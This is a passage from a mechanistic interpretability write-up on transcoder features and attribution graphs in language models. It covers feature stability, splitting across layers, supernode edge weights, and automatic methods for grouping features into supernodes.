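Low stability doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, because two runs can split the same concept into different sets of features, none of which match. Training length may also affect stability. These transcoders all had 15,000 training steps, so the average feature in the widest had about one thirty-second as many activations to learn from as the average feature in the narrowest. At a width of 262,000, features that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting vectors, so training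 had only partly changed the direction of many of them.

The size of the stable core also depends on the training method. At 262,000 features, JumpReLU transcoders from a different training setup had 67,000 stable features, about three times as many as the TopK transcoders. Only about 13,000 of the features in a JumpReLU transcoder were neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest of the stable set. In the same setup, doubling the width from 524,000 to a million left the number of features that fired at about 262,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the wider transcoders started with encoder vectors that were too small.

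### Better reconstruction without better predictions

A feature can improve reconstruction without mattering much to the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and passing the result through a trained linear map. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities, with zero meaning no change. Pruning neurons this way gave a lower KL divergence than using transcoders, although the reconstruction error was substantially higher. Adding more trainable terms reduced the error but not the divergence. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

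The comparison probably favours the neurons, because the linear map is trained directly on KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction. It also doesn't vary width, so it doesn't show whether the features a wider dictionary adds have less effect than the others.

A comparison of Jacobians supports the same conclusion. The Jacobian of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The similarity was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. The other features therefore capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input, although even the full transcoder matches this response poorly.

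Yet some of those features capture real distinctions in the text. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and picked the single transcoder feature or neuron that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. A wide dictionary can have a feature for each such pair, and a graph with more of these nodes describes the text more specifically. It remains unclear whether the model treats each pair as a separate unit.

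In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested, and at most a third in early layers. Retraining the dictionary would probably change many of the remaining nodes. Their combined effect may change less, since Li could rebuild most of one run's graph from combinations of another run's features. If so, counting these nodes individually treats an arbitrary division of the computation as part of its complexity.

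### The same feature at several layers

Nodes can also repeat from layer to layer, as in the chain of seven Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found with per-layer transcoders. On that prompt, the average path to the answer has 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which collapses the chain. Both dictionaries have 10 million features, so width does not explain the difference in path length.

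A plausible cause of the repetition is that the residual stream grows with depth in many models. A signal that stays the same size becomes relatively weaker, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. A per-layer transcoder needs a separate feature at each layer where this amplification happens.

Splitting adds more nodes and edges when a graph contains several copies of a feature. If a wider dictionary replaced each of the seven Copenhagen features with two that fire together, the graph would gain seven nodes, and the number of possible edges among the Copenhagen features would rise from 21 to 84. The same split would add one node in a CLT with one Copenhagen feature.

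In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds reinforce each other through later layers. If the model works this way, the CLT doesn't show it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possible warning sign in two public CLTs: the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

### Supernodes

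Researchers often merge nodes that play the same role on a prompt into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different letter cases and contexts. For this acronym, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one.

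They define the edge from a source group S to a target group T as

$$E_{T,S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T} x_i \sum_{j\in S} A_{i,j}}{\sum_{i\in T} x_i},$$

where A_{i,j} is the share of node i's input that comes from node j, and x_i is the share that comes from outside i's own group. The inner sum adds up what the source group contributes to one member of the target group. The formula then averages over the members, with less weight on those that get most of their input from their own group.

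Suppose the target group has two members. One gets all its input from outside the group, half of it from the source group. The other gets 80% of its input from its partner and 10% from the source group. The edge weight is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1)/1.2, or about 0.43, while a plain average would be 0.30. A node that mainly amplifies its partner, like a later Copenhagen feature, therefore lowers the edge weight only a little.

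The formula also keeps edge weights the same when a feature splits cleanly. If a source feature splits into five parts that share its effect, the inner sum stays the same, as long as all five are in the group and their effects have the same direction. If a target feature splits into parts with the same inputs, the average stays the same. So a grouped graph could keep its size and edge weights as the dictionary widens, if the grouping method finds all the parts.

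### Automatic grouping

Manual grouping is slow. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering nodes by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. Later methods use more information about each feature.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, describe each feature by the hidden states on which it fires most strongly, weighted by its activation. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of turning one weighted set into the other:

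$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,C_{pq},$$

where C_{pq} is the distance between hidden states p and q, and π_{pq} is how much weight moves from one to the other. Rescaling a feature's activations has no effect on the distance. Two features can also be close without ever firing on the same token, which matters for the parts of a split feature. A standard clustering algorithm then forms the groups, keeping the average distance between members of the same group as small as possible.

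In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group MLP neurons by which input tokens drive them and which output tokens they promote. They choose the number of groups by hand, and tested 16 and 64 on prompts about state capitals. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Neither score is high enough to suggest that the neurons fall naturally into a particular number of groups.

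*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revision of the earlier probe-prompting paper, tests each feature on several related prompts and merges features that share a role and a name. Its graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has 1,182 CLT features, 458 of which the method places in eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Counting only the grouped features, the graph has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human grouping for the same prompt has 21 features in five groups, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic version uses about 22 times as many features but only three more groups.

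In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model write a description of each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. They tested this on 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B, in which the annotators had sorted an average of 33.7 features into 6.6 groups.

| Graph | Features available | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, most influential features only | 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
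| The same graphs, more features | 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| The same graphs, all features left after pruning | about 585 | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Birardi and Paulo, Dallas prompt | 1,182 | 458 | 8 |

Grouping reduces the number of edges even more than the number of nodes. The 458 features on the Dallas prompt could have up to about 105,000 edges, while eight groups can have at most 56, counting both directions.

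### Would a grouped graph stay the same size?

When Patel and colleagues included features from further down the same dictionary's influence ranking, the number of grouped features rose almost eightfold while the number of groups rose by 17%. If the features that a wider dictionary adds behaved the same way, the grouped graph would hardly grow, but those features could differ from the ones tested.

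The method also discourages new groups. The language model forms groups from the 50 most influential features, then adds the rest in batches, with instructions to rarely create new groups. A final pass merges similar groups and drops irrelevant ones. Without that pass, the full graphs averaged 11.1 groups instead of 8.3. The group count also leaves out around two-thirds of the features in the full graphs, which end up in no group.

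A better test would apply one grouping method, with no preset number of groups, to graphs from dictionaries of several widths at the same L0. Parts of a split feature should fall into the same group, leaving the number of groups unchanged. Features for computation that the narrower dictionary left in its error nodes should often form new groups. The number of groups would then be a better measure of what is new than the number of nodes, which changes partly because of how splitting interacts with the pruning threshold.

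Other methods address the problem in the dictionary itself. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors, so it can describe narrow features as combinations of broader ones. The nested training of a Matryoshka dictionary encourages early features to stay general while later ones add detail. Ameisen and colleagues mention both as possible remedies but tested neither on attribution graphs.

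Matryoshka training changes which features a dictionary learns. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated their word-pair test on Qwen 3 4B with two transcoders of 262,144 features each. The chosen feature's strongest example contained the word pair 21.7% of the time with Matryoshka training and 2.6% without it. Dictionaries of equal width can therefore differ in how specific their features are, which makes width an imperfect measure of detail. Bolik and colleagues saw similar feature losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which suggests that nesting alone will not make the nodes consistent from prompt to prompt.

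### What grouping can lose

The main objection to grouping is that it can erase distinctions the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their manual groups probably lose information. In their work on addition, they found that Haiku solves "36+59=" with separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the tens digit did not. A single group for "36" would merge the two paths and hide their separate effects. Patel and colleagues had the same problem with arithmetic prompts, where their group labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

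A distinction matters to a graph only if it makes a difference on the graph's prompt, and a grouping method can check for this. Arora and colleagues score the similarity of two neurons as the harmonic mean of their input similarity and output similarity, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore have a similarity of zero. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for an ordinary clustering method.

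Interventions also suggest that groups can capture real roles. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and its capital and amplified those for Texas. The model then answered "Austin" for 40 of 49 states with their automatic groups and 38 with human ones. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer never worked, and choosing the most influential features regardless of group worked for at most 6 states.

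Such a test changes whole groups at once, so it can't show that a group's members are interchangeable. Changing them one at a time would show whether they are. Members that are interchangeable on one prompt may not be on another. For example, the three "Digital" features differ in the letter case they respond to, which doesn't matter for the acronym but could matter if the model had to copy the word exactly.
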